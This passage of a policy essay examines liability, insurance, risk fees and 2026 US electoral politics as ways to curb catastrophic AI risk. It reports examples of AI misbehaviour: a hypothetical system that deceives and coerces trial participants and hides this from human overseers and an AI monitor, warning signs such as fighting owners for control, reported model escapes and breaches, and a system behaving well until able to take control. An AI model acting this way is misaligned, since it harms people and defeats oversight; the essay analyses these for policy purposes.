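The result can reverse when there are two industries. In Pinter's example, installing more AI in the device industry makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which encourages the AI agents in software companies to do more useful work. Total diversion falls, so the market was investing too little in AI for devices. Each investor in Pinter's model is also tiny, whereas only a few companies develop the most advanced AI. A developer that accounts for a third of the total risk can't reasonably treat that risk as beyond its control, so it has more reason to hold back than any investor in the model.

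An accident at one AI company could also hurt the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an "AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979, could devastate the entire industry. Each developer would prefer the others to pay for the precautions that protect them all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that this kind of free-riding leads to too little spending on safety even when everyone agrees the measures are worthwhile.

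A company that won't slow down alone may still want a rule that slows everyone. Anthropic, for example, develops some of the most advanced models and argues that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause such development.

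## Can liability and insurance make those who take the risk pay for it?

A rule that slows every developer requires a government to decide how much caution is enough. Liability lets each developer decide, but makes it pay for the harm it causes. This liability comes from tort law, which covers car accidents, medical malpractice and most other civil wrongs except breaches of contract. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that drivers have a reason to slow down if they would have to compensate anyone they hit.

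The same reasoning applies to the developer in the earlier example, which released its model a month early because it would bear only 5% of a possible $100 billion loss. If it had to pay for all the damage, releasing early would add $1 billion to its expected costs, five times what it stood to gain, so it would wait.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) prefers liability to a tax because nobody can measure how much risk an AI company's decision adds, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide is easy to tax. Liability also works when the government doesn't know how to make a model safe, because it gives a developer with doubts about its model a reason to hold the model back until better safety tools exist, even if no regulation requires it.

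### Negligence and strict liability

American tort law already requires AI developers, like everyone else, to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, so a negligent developer may have to pay for the harm it causes, as Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung point out in Lawfare. But reasonable care mostly means following established safety practices, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still run a large risk.

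Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American law already applies strict liability to some unusually dangerous activities, such as using dynamite. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* called for applying it to advanced AI too.

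Ramakrishnan defends negligence in a separate law review article, partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. This is a difficulty for strict liability. If a model would bring society $3 billion in benefits and $1 billion in expected harm, but earn its developer only $500 million, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would not release it. Weil argues that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants or prizes, rather than by excusing companies from paying for the harm.

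### When the damage exceeds the company

A court can't take more from a company than the company has. Lawyers call a defendant who couldn't pay the damages "judgment-proof", and a big enough disaster would make any AI company judgment-proof.

The policy analyst Dean Ball gives the example of a cyberattack that uses one of Anthropic's models and does $5 trillion of damage. That is about six times what Anthropic was worth at the time (about $800 billion), so the lawsuits would bankrupt it. Ball concludes that companies have little incentive to avoid such disasters if doing so costs them money now. He has since joined OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

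Baker (2026), in *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, quotes this passage and tries to measure the incentive. Much of a company's market value is goodwill, so Baker assumes that damages of $400 billion would be enough to bankrupt an $800 billion company. If the attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, its expected damage is $500 million, but the company's own expected loss is only $40 million, or 8% of that. In Baker's model, each dollar of safety spending reduces risk less than the one before, so the company would still spend $13.3 million, 38% of the $35.2 million that would be best for society. The remaining risk would be 12.5 times as high as if the company had spent the full $35.2 million.

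Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). On Baker's assumptions, that raises its expected loss from $40 million to $75 million. Growth gives AI companies more to lose, which slightly strengthens their incentive to prevent a disaster. But once the damage is enough to ruin the company, its owners lose the same amount whether the total is $1 trillion or $5 trillion, so they have no financial reason to pay for measures that would only make a huge disaster smaller.

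In Oxford Law Blogs (2025), Benjamin Gil Friedman suggests holding all frontier companies jointly liable for catastrophic damage that the responsible company can't cover. This would also give them a reason to monitor each other. Five companies of similar size could pay about five times as much as one. That might cover the cyberattack Ball describes if all five were as rich as Anthropic, but not a much larger disaster.

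Nobody could sue after extinction, and a lesser catastrophe might stop the courts from working. Some harms are also too indirect for a lawsuit. In Weil's hypothetical example, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it and start to catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that does damage. No court would hold Meta liable for the damage.

### Making near misses expensive

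Weil proposes that courts charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that risk. The charge would take the form of punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation.

Weil describes an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm. Compensation comes to $10 million, a small sum for a large company.

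The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe too large to insure, which would have caused $1 trillion in damage on average. The catastrophe didn't happen, but the court awards its expected damage, 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, as punitive damages. Each of the 100 participants receives $20 million of this as well as their $100,000, so the developer pays $2.01 billion in total.

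Current American law would not allow this award. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and judges are reluctant to let them greatly exceed compensation. Here they would be 200 times as large. State courts could change these doctrines, but Weil thinks legislation would be better, because developers will become more careful only if they know about the liability in advance.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar scheme in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. Hanson is less worried about AI than many, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. His formula for the damages is:

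D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, M and F are numbers the government chooses in advance, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The first seven signs are that the AI system was improving itself, acting as an agent, able to do a wide range of tasks, deceiving people on purpose, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control, or stealing property. The eighth is that its owners were negligent in monitoring it.

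If M is $10 million and F is 4, and a court finds three of these signs in the clinical trial, the developer owes ($10 million + $10 million) × 4³, or $1.28 billion. A fourth sign would raise this to $5.12 billion. The court only has to count signs, which is easier than estimating the chance of a catastrophe. But the government still has to choose F, and the formula gives the same weight to a system's ability to do many tasks as to its fighting its owners. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, said he could see the scheme helping if it applied worldwide.

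### Problems with near-miss damages

Weil's version relies on juries to estimate a probability that experts disagree about. In the clinical trial case, a jury that put the risk at 0.02% would award $200 million in punitive damages, while one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, expects the estimates to be improvised and erratic, and warns that companies may decide good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

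Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, and have to do it before anyone has seen how the system fails. Juries' estimates don't need to be accurate, as long as they are too high about as often as too low, because a developer planning ahead will respond to the average.

That holds only if the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose juries are equally likely to award nothing or $4 billion when the right figure is $2 billion. A developer with only $2 billion would pay an average of $1 billion, because it could pay only half of the larger award. Erratic juries would therefore make small developers pay too little, even if the awards were right on average.

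The awards may also be too large for anyone to pay once juries include the risk of extinction. In the podcast, Weil imagines a system that might kill a million people, with a probability of 0.01%, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of one in a million. At $10 million per life, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second.

Weil admits that small accidents could be too rare for the scheme to work. The $2 billion award is enough only if a developer that takes this risk is certain to face a successful lawsuit. If one such deployment in ten leads to an accident and a successful lawsuit, the expected punitive damages are $200 million, so the award would have to be $20 billion.

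Small hacking accidents involving AI are not rare. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, describe how OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment and breached the AI company Hugging Face, and how Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. They ask whether a developer could be liable for an AI agent's intrusion under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whose drafters did not have AI agents in mind. These incidents are much weaker evidence about other dangers. If a system behaved well until it was strong enough to take control, there would be no earlier accident for which courts could punish its developer.

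Companies might also learn to prevent small accidents while leaving the risk of a catastrophe unchanged. A developer could, for example, stop its models from running clinical trials without making them any less deceptive. Weil would counter this by setting the highest damages for cases where the precautions that would have prevented the accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but it gives the jury a second hard question. If the jury gets it wrong, the small accidents that warn the public could stop while the risk of a catastrophe remains.

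The rarity of small accidents is the most serious of these problems, since better experts or clearer jury instructions can't fix it. Near-miss damages look most useful for AI systems that fail often and clumsily before they fail badly.

### The nuclear precedent

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. A developer that dismissed the risk would still have to persuade an insurer to cover it, and would start paying premiums as soon as it deployed the model. Trout (2024) adds in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger, so a second opinion is particularly valuable.

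The American nuclear industry is the model for using liability and insurance in this way. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a nuclear power company could owe after an accident and required it to carry insurance up to that limit. The government backed the industry with an indemnity scheme. The plant's operator is liable whether or not it was at fault, and victims can't sue its suppliers, so everyone knows in advance who will pay.

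Because a nuclear accident could cause such large losses, insurers pool their money and offer liability cover through a single body, American Nuclear Insurers. There have been too few accidents to calculate premiums from past claims, so the pool studies how an accident could happen and sends specialised engineers to inspect nuclear plants. The industry's own safety body also inspects them. When one company did not act on its warnings, the safety body shared them with the company's board and the federal regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs.

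Trout wants a similar system for AI disasters and for accidents that could easily have become disasters. The system would cap developers' liability, because premiums would otherwise be prohibitive. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make companies do less without making them more careful.

The $200 billion figure is now too low. Trout also says the cap should be well above what a developer could pay by itself, but on Baker's assumptions a company worth $1.5 trillion already has $750 billion to lose. A $200 billion cap would protect such a company from most of the loss it now faces.

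Weil rejects the nuclear model because the public bears any damage above the cap. That may be acceptable for nuclear power, which regulators know how to make safe, but Weil argues that AI developers most need to worry about the losses above the cap. The nuclear system is a good model for compensating victims but a poor way to deter the largest disasters.

### The government as insurer

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks*, Trout proposes that the government insure the losses that private insurers can't cover and require every developer of a large model to pay a risk-based fee for each training run. The nuclear indemnity fees were instead based on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower its fee by running the plant more safely.

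To set the fee, a government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters and ask experts, including the developers, how likely each one is. For the catastrophe in Weil's example, the fee would be the same $2 billion, but the developer would pay it in advance and without a trial.

Developers would be tempted to give low estimates. Trout's solution is the "Bayesian truth serum", a method that pays people for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. If the experts predict that 20% of them will put a risk above 1%, and 35% do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. In theory, people who expect most of the others to be honest will earn most by being honest too. The agency could also ignore a developer's answers when it calculates that developer's own fee.

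This may get experts to answer honestly, but they can still be wrong. The concerned and sceptical forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study sincerely disagreed by a factor of more than 100, so a fee based on one group's estimates would seem unreasonable to the other.

Unlike a lawsuit, the fee works even for extinction. Neither a company nor the government could pay out afterwards, but the government would already have collected the money. Trout acknowledges that the fee is in effect a tax on risk. But at $10 million per life, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee for a single training run. At the probabilities most surveyed experts give, the full fee would amount to a ban. A government that wanted AI development to continue would have to charge less than the expected damage, and it could not work out how much less from the survey.

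Trout would spend some of the revenue on safety research, using a matching formula that favours projects many developers support. Under the standard version, a project that receives $1 million from each of ten developers ends up with $100 million, while one that receives $10 million from a single developer gets nothing extra. The scheme would therefore need a way to stop developers from trading contributions.

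### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurance can also make companies careless, because someone else will pay for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, December 2025) examines when insurers reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers can inspect customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to cover them, and pay for safety research. But they have underpriced risks to win customers, and have encouraged companies to follow safety procedures only for show or to hide information that might help someone sue them.

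Trout concludes that insurance does the most good for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers can punish a maker of faulty products by going elsewhere, but bystanders can't. Insurance also helps more when companies couldn't pay the full damages or are too optimistic, and Trout thinks both are true of frontier AI.

Requiring developers to buy a little cover for every kind of accident could still do harm, because insurers would compete for the business and have little reason to study the worst risks. Trout recommends requiring cover only for catastrophic risks, from one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual, which its customers own together. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the optimism about insurance deserves some caution, though a single mutual would not obviously benefit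 a private insurer.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Private insurance falls far short of covering a catastrophe. In the 2024 podcast, Weil said that policies tended to have a maximum of around $10 billion, which is enough to cover 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life.

Much of the existing cover is also accidental. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that never mention AI, so insurers have not charged for it. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from these policies, while others sell cover designed for it. EconoFact notes that exclusions may be hard to enforce because it can be difficult to prove whether AI was involved in a cyberattack.

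Insurers normally start with a small amount of cover and expand it as they collect data on losses. AI changes too quickly for this approach, since the length of tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every four months. One fault could also produce claims from thousands of customers at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills, undermines the assumption that cyber losses will be limited and fairly rare.

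Trout and colleagues think that insurance policies designed for AI could cover billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. That would help a business whose AI agent makes an expensive mistake, but the cyberattack Ball describes would do about a thousand times more damage. For disasters on that scale, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer for developers, government support, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise recommends that Congress prepare a backstop modelled on the one for nuclear accidents.

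Insurers might stop offering cover after a disaster even if they could afford the claims. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the collapse of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers reacted the same way. This risk gives governments a reason to arrange support for insurers in advance, apart from any aim of making developers more careful.

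### RAND's panel of experts

The RAND study by Romanosky and colleagues gives some idea of how such measures compare with the alternatives. Its panel judged whether each of 11 categories of legal and policy measures would encourage developers to make a catastrophe less likely, and how desirable and feasible each was.

The panel had little confidence in most of them. It rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the two most promising categories. The lowest ratings went to mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may do what.

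These scores don't rank the measures by how much they would reduce the risk. Voluntary standards are easier to introduce than mandatory ones, and the panel expected little from the federal government, so a strong measure could score badly because nobody thought it would pass. The panel was also small, with 24 people.

The top two measures could both make liability work better, though neither makes a developer pay for the risk it takes. Juries and insurers can't judge a risk that a company has kept secret, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to keep it secret. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers. Voluntary standards can also gain legal force, because courts often look to an industry's own standards when deciding whether a company was negligent. A developer that ignored a standard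 its competitors followed would find it harder to convince a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

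## Do politicians gain votes by preventing disasters that may never come?

Most ways of making developers pay for risk, including compulsory insurance and fees on training runs, would need new laws, and the politicians who pass them want to win the next election. Few elections have tested whether voters reward politicians for reducing the risk from AI. Floods, hurricanes and earthquakes provide more evidence, because governments can spend money either on preparing for them or on helping victims afterwards.

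### Relief and preparedness

In 2009 Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra published a study of how American voters respond to spending on disaster relief and disaster preparedness. They compared each county's presidential election results with its disaster damage and the federal spending it received. Malhotra summarised the results early in the Covid-19 pandemic in an article on Good Authority, a political science website.

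Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there at the next presidential election. A dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Relief, which usually reaches victims as cheques, did not reduce future damage.

In a hypothetical county with 200,000 residents, half of whom vote, $1.8 million of extra disaster relief would win the president's party about 770 votes. Spending the same money on preparedness would prevent about $27 million of damage but win no votes.

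Healy and Malhotra suggested several reasons why voters don't reward preparedness spending, though they had no direct evidence for them. Voters may not know about the spending, may care little about the future, or may prefer a cheque to shared protection such as a flood wall. The president who funds the wall may also have left office by the time a storm comes, so a successor gets the credit.

Interest in preparedness can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and flood walls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. In 2008 only 2% named flood protection as a top concern. Malhotra blames short attention spans, though some residents may have moved on to other problems because repairs were under way.

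### Why rational voters might punish prevention

These explanations mostly assume that voters are badly informed or short-sighted. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a formal model to show that even fully rational voters may punish a politician who spends more on prevention, because they don't know the politician's motives.

Suppose one politician in ten is self-serving and likes flood walls because they bring contracts for friends. Self-serving politicians propose a wall 90% of the time, while honest ones do so only 20% of the time because they worry about how it will look. Out of 100 politicians, 9 self-serving ones and 18 honest ones propose a wall, so a voter who hears a proposal should put the chance that the politician is self-serving at one in three. The chance is only one in ten for an unknown challenger, so the voter prefers the challenger.

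Of the 73 politicians who propose nothing, only one is self-serving, so voters re-elect them. Honest politicians notice this and propose even fewer walls, which makes voters more suspicious of each proposal. Gailmard and Patty's model shows the same pattern. Voters in it know that they are getting too little prevention, but they re-elect incumbents at very high rates and would vote against anyone who offered more.

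The model shows that this could happen, and it fits Healy and Malhotra's results. But those results would look much the same if voters never heard about preparedness spending, which is an easier problem to fix.

Voters could have a similar suspicion about AI. A senator who proposes expensive safety tests may want to prevent a catastrophe or to help the large companies that can afford the tests. Giving the work to people who can't do the senator any favours could reduce the suspicion. When Americans chose the three bodies they would trust most to regulate AI, 48% included independent experts from outside government and the industry, 33% a new federal agency and 21% the AI companies, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

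### Evidence that voters value prevention

Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted, but voters who want flood walls can't reward a president for building one if they never hear about it. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) therefore asked people directly what they wanted, using two large national surveys from 2021 and 2023, including one sample of 2,932 American adults.

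Gilens and colleagues designed their surveys to detect people who praise prevention only because it sounds responsible. They began with open questions, to see whether anyone would mention prevention unprompted. They made respondents choose between prevention and either relief, lower taxes or other programmes, and showed them arguments for putting relief first. They also described hypothetical candidates with different records on disaster spending.

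A large majority wanted more spending on prevention, even at the expense of other things, and preferred prevention to relief. Candidates gained more support from prevention than from relief. People who distrust the government also supported prevention, although Gailmard and Patty's reasoning implies they should be especially suspicious of it.

Respondents were not a random sample of Americans, and people can support a flood wall in a survey without paying for it. Gilens and colleagues therefore also looked at real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures. They could find an earlier opinion poll in only one case, and its result was close to the vote.

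These findings are compatible with Healy and Malhotra's. People who vote directly on a policy or answer a survey about it can read what the policy is, but in a presidential election they have to find out for themselves. If that explains the difference, politicians could win votes by publicising their prevention efforts, though they may not realise this. Gilens and colleagues cite a study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. In the same study, residents who had been told what their state spent thought it should spend about six times as much on both.

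In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) tested the effect of information on how 2,618 Americans would divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. Gilens and colleagues report that the median respondent gave 48% to preparedness. The federal government, by contrast, spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, by Bechtel and Mannino's count. Gilens and colleagues cite estimates of between two and 15 times.

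Bechtel and Mannino try to explain why so many voters oppose preparedness, whereas Gilens and colleagues interpret the 48% as strong support for it. The second interpretation seems more accurate, although people who have to divide money between two worthy causes may split it evenly without thinking much about either.

Respondents also considered a dam on a river that floods once every ten years. The dam would reduce the damage from a flood by $20 million, and Bechtel and Mannino randomly set its cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. More than 60% of respondents supported it. Support fell as the cost rose, and in a separate experiment it also depended on what people learned about how well prevention works. These effects were similar for supporters of both parties.

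Neither living through a disaster nor expecting one made a consistent difference to people's views, but patient people were more willing to invest in preparedness. This suggests that politicians can win support for prevention by explaining what it costs and saves, even among people who have never been through a disaster.

That is harder to do for AI. The dam had a known cost and benefit, and people have seen rivers flood. A politician who wants money for AI safety can't offer a figure like the $20 million, because nobody has measured how much risk the spending would remove.

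### What a voter gains from being right

Even people who want prevention have little reason to study AI before they vote. Suppose again that a safety rule would reduce expected damage by $10 billion a year, or about $30 per American. A voter might have a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding a close race for Congress, and the winner might have a 1 in 100 chance of deciding whether the rule passes. One vote then has a 1 in 10 million chance of getting the rule passed, so its expected value to the voter is about 0.0003 cents a year, which is too little to justify spending an evening reading about AI.

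In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan applies this reasoning to beliefs as well as votes. A mistaken political belief does almost no harm to the person who holds it, so people can believe whatever feels good or suits their friends. Caplan calls this "rational irrationality". It could explain why people might ignore a danger to their own lives. Someone who owns shares in an AI company, or who thinks talk of extinction sounds unhinged, needs only a weak reason to dismiss the risk, because their opinion hardly affects it.

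But a voter loses just as little by exaggerating the danger as by dismissing it. The argument is therefore a reason to expect badly informed opinions about AI, but it doesn't show whether they will be too relaxed or too alarmed.

This argument also assumes that voters care only about themselves. The rule in the example is worth $10 billion a year to the whole country, so a 1 in 10 million chance of bringing it about is worth $1,000 a year to Americans as a group. Someone who cares about other people could reasonably spend an evening for that chance. Most voters will still rely on shortcuts such as party labels, endorsements and advertisements, and campaign groups can pay for the advertisements.

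### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of campaign groups spent heavily on the American midterm elections of November 2026 to influence AI policy. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who are among the largest investors in AI companies. Public First wants stricter rules. One of its groups, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to federal filings reported by Scripps News (2026).

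Donors to both networks therefore have a commercial interest in AI. Light regulation would save developers and their investors money. Strict regulation would cost Anthropic money too, but it might do more harm to competitors that spend less on safety. Voters cannot easily tell how much of either side's spending comes from conviction, which is the same difficulty they face in Gailmard and Patty's model.

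The results in the table come from a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit (2026), which was published before the final result was known in two of the races Leading the Future had entered.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41 | 10 |
| Success rate | 85% | 59% |

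The success rates are weak evidence of which message voters preferred. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that both networks largely stayed out of the general election after fighting over party primaries, and that the candidates Leading the Future supported in November were mostly in safe seats. A group that backs only candidates who are sure to win will have a 100% success rate even if it changes no votes. The candidates it helped may still be more willing to listen to it.

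Campaign spending may not secure the policies its funders want. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the winner of the race for governor of Florida. Donalds then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among the main beneficiaries of the group's spending, called for "federal guardrails".

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores and Public First spent $15 million on his side, but he lost. The result is therefore poor evidence that money decides elections, although Miller and colleagues describe him as buried by the technology industry's money. It also doesn't show that voters disliked the law, since people choose between candidates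 for many reasons.

Leading the Future lost funding after its win in the primary. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation. The investor Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, later said he would not give again.

In November, two other politicians who wrote state AI laws won seats in the House with Public First's help: Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Rutinel had made this record central to the campaign. Leading the Future also lost unexpectedly in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. It had spent more than $4.1 million there on the Republican senator Darline Graham.

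A strict AI law is easier to block than to pass. It has to get through both the House and the Senate, and the president can veto it, so its supporters need allies in all three places. Because a bill usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, 41 senators can stop it even if the House and the president support it.

### How much did voters care about AI?

Public concern about AI was already widespread before the campaign. Political Wire's *Most Voters Are Wary of AI* (2026) reported that 57% of registered voters told NBC News in March 2026 that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. But a politician also needs to know how much weight voters give the issue when they decide how to vote, which is called its salience.

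Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, regularly asks Americans to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7% included AI. The share was 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in early October, after prominent people in the industry had warned of catastrophe. That is about as many as chose crime or taxes, but far fewer than the 61% who chose inflation and the cost of living.

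The warnings can't explain the whole rise, because AI was already becoming more important to voters before them. Blue Rose Research (2026), a Democratic polling firm, found in January that voters ranked AI only 29th out of 39 issues, but its importance had grown more than any other issue's over the previous year.

Other polls gave very different results on how much AI mattered to voters. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites a New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) discusses an NBC News poll in which 3% called AI data centres the country's most important issue. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports much higher figures from an NBC exit poll of people who had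 just voted, in which 23% considered data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33% a "major" factor. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) gives a figure in between.

| What voters or adults said | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI and data centres are the most important issue in my vote | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 1% |
| AI data centres are the country's most important issue | NBC News, October | 3% |
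| AI is one of the top five issues for the president and Congress | Navigator Research, October | 21% |
| AI is very important to my vote | Pew Research Center, October | 44% |
| Data centres were crucial or a major factor in my vote | NBC News exit poll, November | 56% |

Most of the differences probably come from the polls asking different questions. Fewer people will name AI as the most important issue than will call it a major one, because they can name only one most important issue but call a dozen major. AI's 44% in Pew's poll placed it 11th out of 16 issues, far behind the economy at 84%. Some of the questions also ask about AI and others about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it.

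Even 1% of voters could matter in a close race, because their switching from one candidate to the other would change the margin by two percentage points. But people who say AI is their main concern may already firmly prefer one party, in which case they would not switch.

Poll questions about a single issue tend to overstate how much it affects votes. Nearly three-quarters of voters told Quinnipiac University they would be more likely to support a candidate who wants stricter guardrails on AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), but some of them would never vote for the other party, whatever its candidate said about AI.

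Neither party has yet made AI its own issue. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 32% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 23% trusted Trump and the Republicans more. The other 44% trusted neither or were unsure, compared with only 20% on immigration. An ambitious politician could still build a reputation on AI, as the entrepreneurs in Wilson's theory do.

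### What were voters worried about?

Much of the anger in 2026 was about data centres, and most of that anger had little to do with catastrophe. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, Boudreau (2026) reports that Americans worried most about higher energy bills (44%) and the use of scarce water (38%). Opposition to having a data centre nearby rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026.

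A separate survey of 1,000 adults in August let people explain their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, noise and other effects on daily life in 15%, and utility bills in 10%. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

In November, voters approved nearly all of the 41 local measures on data centres, most of which banned or restricted construction. The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the approved measures were in Ohio, so the results are weaker evidence of national opinion than they would be if the measures had been spread across the country.

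Politicians can't learn much about tail risks from these votes. A new data centre is visible, the people who object to it live nearby, and they can see the result of a ban. A ban may also do little for safety, because a company can build elsewhere. Google, for instance, announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia.

Still, opposition to data centres is partly about AI itself. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety campaign group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent voters' fears of losing their jobs to AI and of rising energy prices.

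When Navigator Research asked Americans for their two biggest concerns about AI, 44% chose its effects on safety and security, ahead of the economy and society at 35% each. The safety category included scams and cyberattacks as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so we can't tell how many of those who chose it were worried about catastrophes such as extinction rather than scams.

Opinions also moved quickly. Between September and October, the share of Americans with a favourable view of AI rose from 42% to 46%, and the share with an unfavourable view fell from 51% to 45%. The share who wanted Congress to make AI a priority rose over the same month. So people can become more attentive to AI without becoming more hostile to it.

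### Which message moves people?

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise campaigners who worry about catastrophe not to lead with it. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that dangers to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest several psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, find it hard to imagine how fast exponential growth is, and pay more attention to things they can relate to their own lives. A parent can imagine a child coming to harm after long conversations with a chatbot, but has nothing to compare with an AI takeover. The success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample, but they answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many still remembered the bombing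 of cities in the Second World War.

Several of the researchers work for organisations that run or advise campaigns. The research also predates the incidents and warnings of 2026, so existential risk might do better with voters now. Jon Ossoff, a Democrat who easily held his Senate seat in Georgia, raised it when he spoke of "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning of human extinction.

Following the advice could also produce laws that do little to prevent a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues expect concern about jobs and children to draw more attention to AI and so create demand for broader regulation. But politicians could satisfy these voters with retraining schemes and age limits for chatbots, neither of which would make an engineered pandemic less likely. The strategy reduces catastrophic risk only if the laws voters ask for also create something that helps prevent it, such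 as a regulator with the power to inspect models.

### An election with a strong national swing

The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, and they would probably have done very well without AI. NPR's *Poll* (2026) found that in mid-October they led 54% to 42% among likely voters, and that only 34% of those surveyed approved of Trump's performance. CBS News (2026) described the vote as a referendum on Trump, with the economy and the cost of living as the main complaints.

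A swing like this makes it hard to see the effect of any one issue. Suppose a Republican won a district by 5 points last time, and the national margin has since shifted 12 points toward the Democrats. A Democrat who campaigns for AI regulation should now win by 7 points even if nobody in the district cares about AI.

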